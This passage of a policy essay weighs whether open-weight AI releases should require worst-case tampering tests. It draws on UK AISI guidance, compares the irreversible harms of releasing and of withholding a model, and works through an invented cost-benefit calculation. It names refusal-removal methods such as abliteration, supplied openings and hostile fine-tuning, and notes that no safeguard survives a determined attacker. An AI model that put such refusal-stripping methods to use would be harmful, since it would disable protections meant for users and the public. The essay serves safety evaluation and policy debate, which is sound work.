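UK AISI's guide to open-weight risks calls worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning a "crucial step" for open-weight releases, because tests of inputs and outputs miss the risks that come from modifying the model. A former OpenAI employee goes further in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, arguing that companies underestimate the risks of all their models, including closed ones, unless they train special versions to see how far a dangerous ability can go. Only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through.

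The best argument for strictness is that a developer can later release a model it wrongly withheld but cannot take back one it wrongly released.

Critics of strict standards can answer that withholding a model can also do irreversible harm. If a hospital cannot use an open model to find flaws in its old software and criminals break in, publishing the model six months later does not undo the attack. Researchers also need published weights to study how models fail, and much of what they know about how fragile refusal training is comes from such work. Most universities and small companies lack the means to run a worst-case test as thorough as OpenAI's, so requiring one could limit open publication to large companies, which need it least.

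A worst-case standard can limit what attackers are able to do with a model once its refusals are gone. Such a standard blocks only models with dangerous skills. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both fine-tuned their models to look for the worst case and still decided to publish them, because they judged that the altered models added little to what attackers could already do. A standard that requires the model to keep refusing would block every capable model, because no known safeguard survives a determined attacker.

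Tampering tests are worth running if the harm they prevent on average exceeds the benefit lost by delaying release. As an invented example, suppose that publishing a model brings 5 units of benefit a month and that the tests delay it by three months, which loses 15 units. Suppose also that the model has a probability p of enabling a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, and that the tests would catch such a model half the time. The tests then prevent 500p units of harm on average, so they are worth the delay if p is above 3%. If they would catch such a model only one time in five, p has to be above 7.5%.

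People who want strict standards tend to think that p is high or the disaster very large. Their opponents tend to think that p is tiny or that the benefits are larger than 5 units a month. Both sides should want tests that catch a larger share of dangerous models, since such tests are worth running at a lower level of risk. Both should also want faster tests. If abliteration, a supplied opening and a short fine-tuning run took three days instead of three months, the delay would lose half a unit of benefits, and the tests would be worth running at a p of 0.1% even if they still caught only half of the dangerous models.

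Cheap tests will not catch half of the dangerous models when the danger comes from skills that only long training brings out. A developer could therefore run the cheap attacks on every model and save the expensive ones for models whose scores come close to the limit once their refusals are removed. K3.1 Pro scored 81% on exploit tasks before anyone outside Moonshot had tried to improve it, so it would have been an obvious candidate for the expensive attacks.
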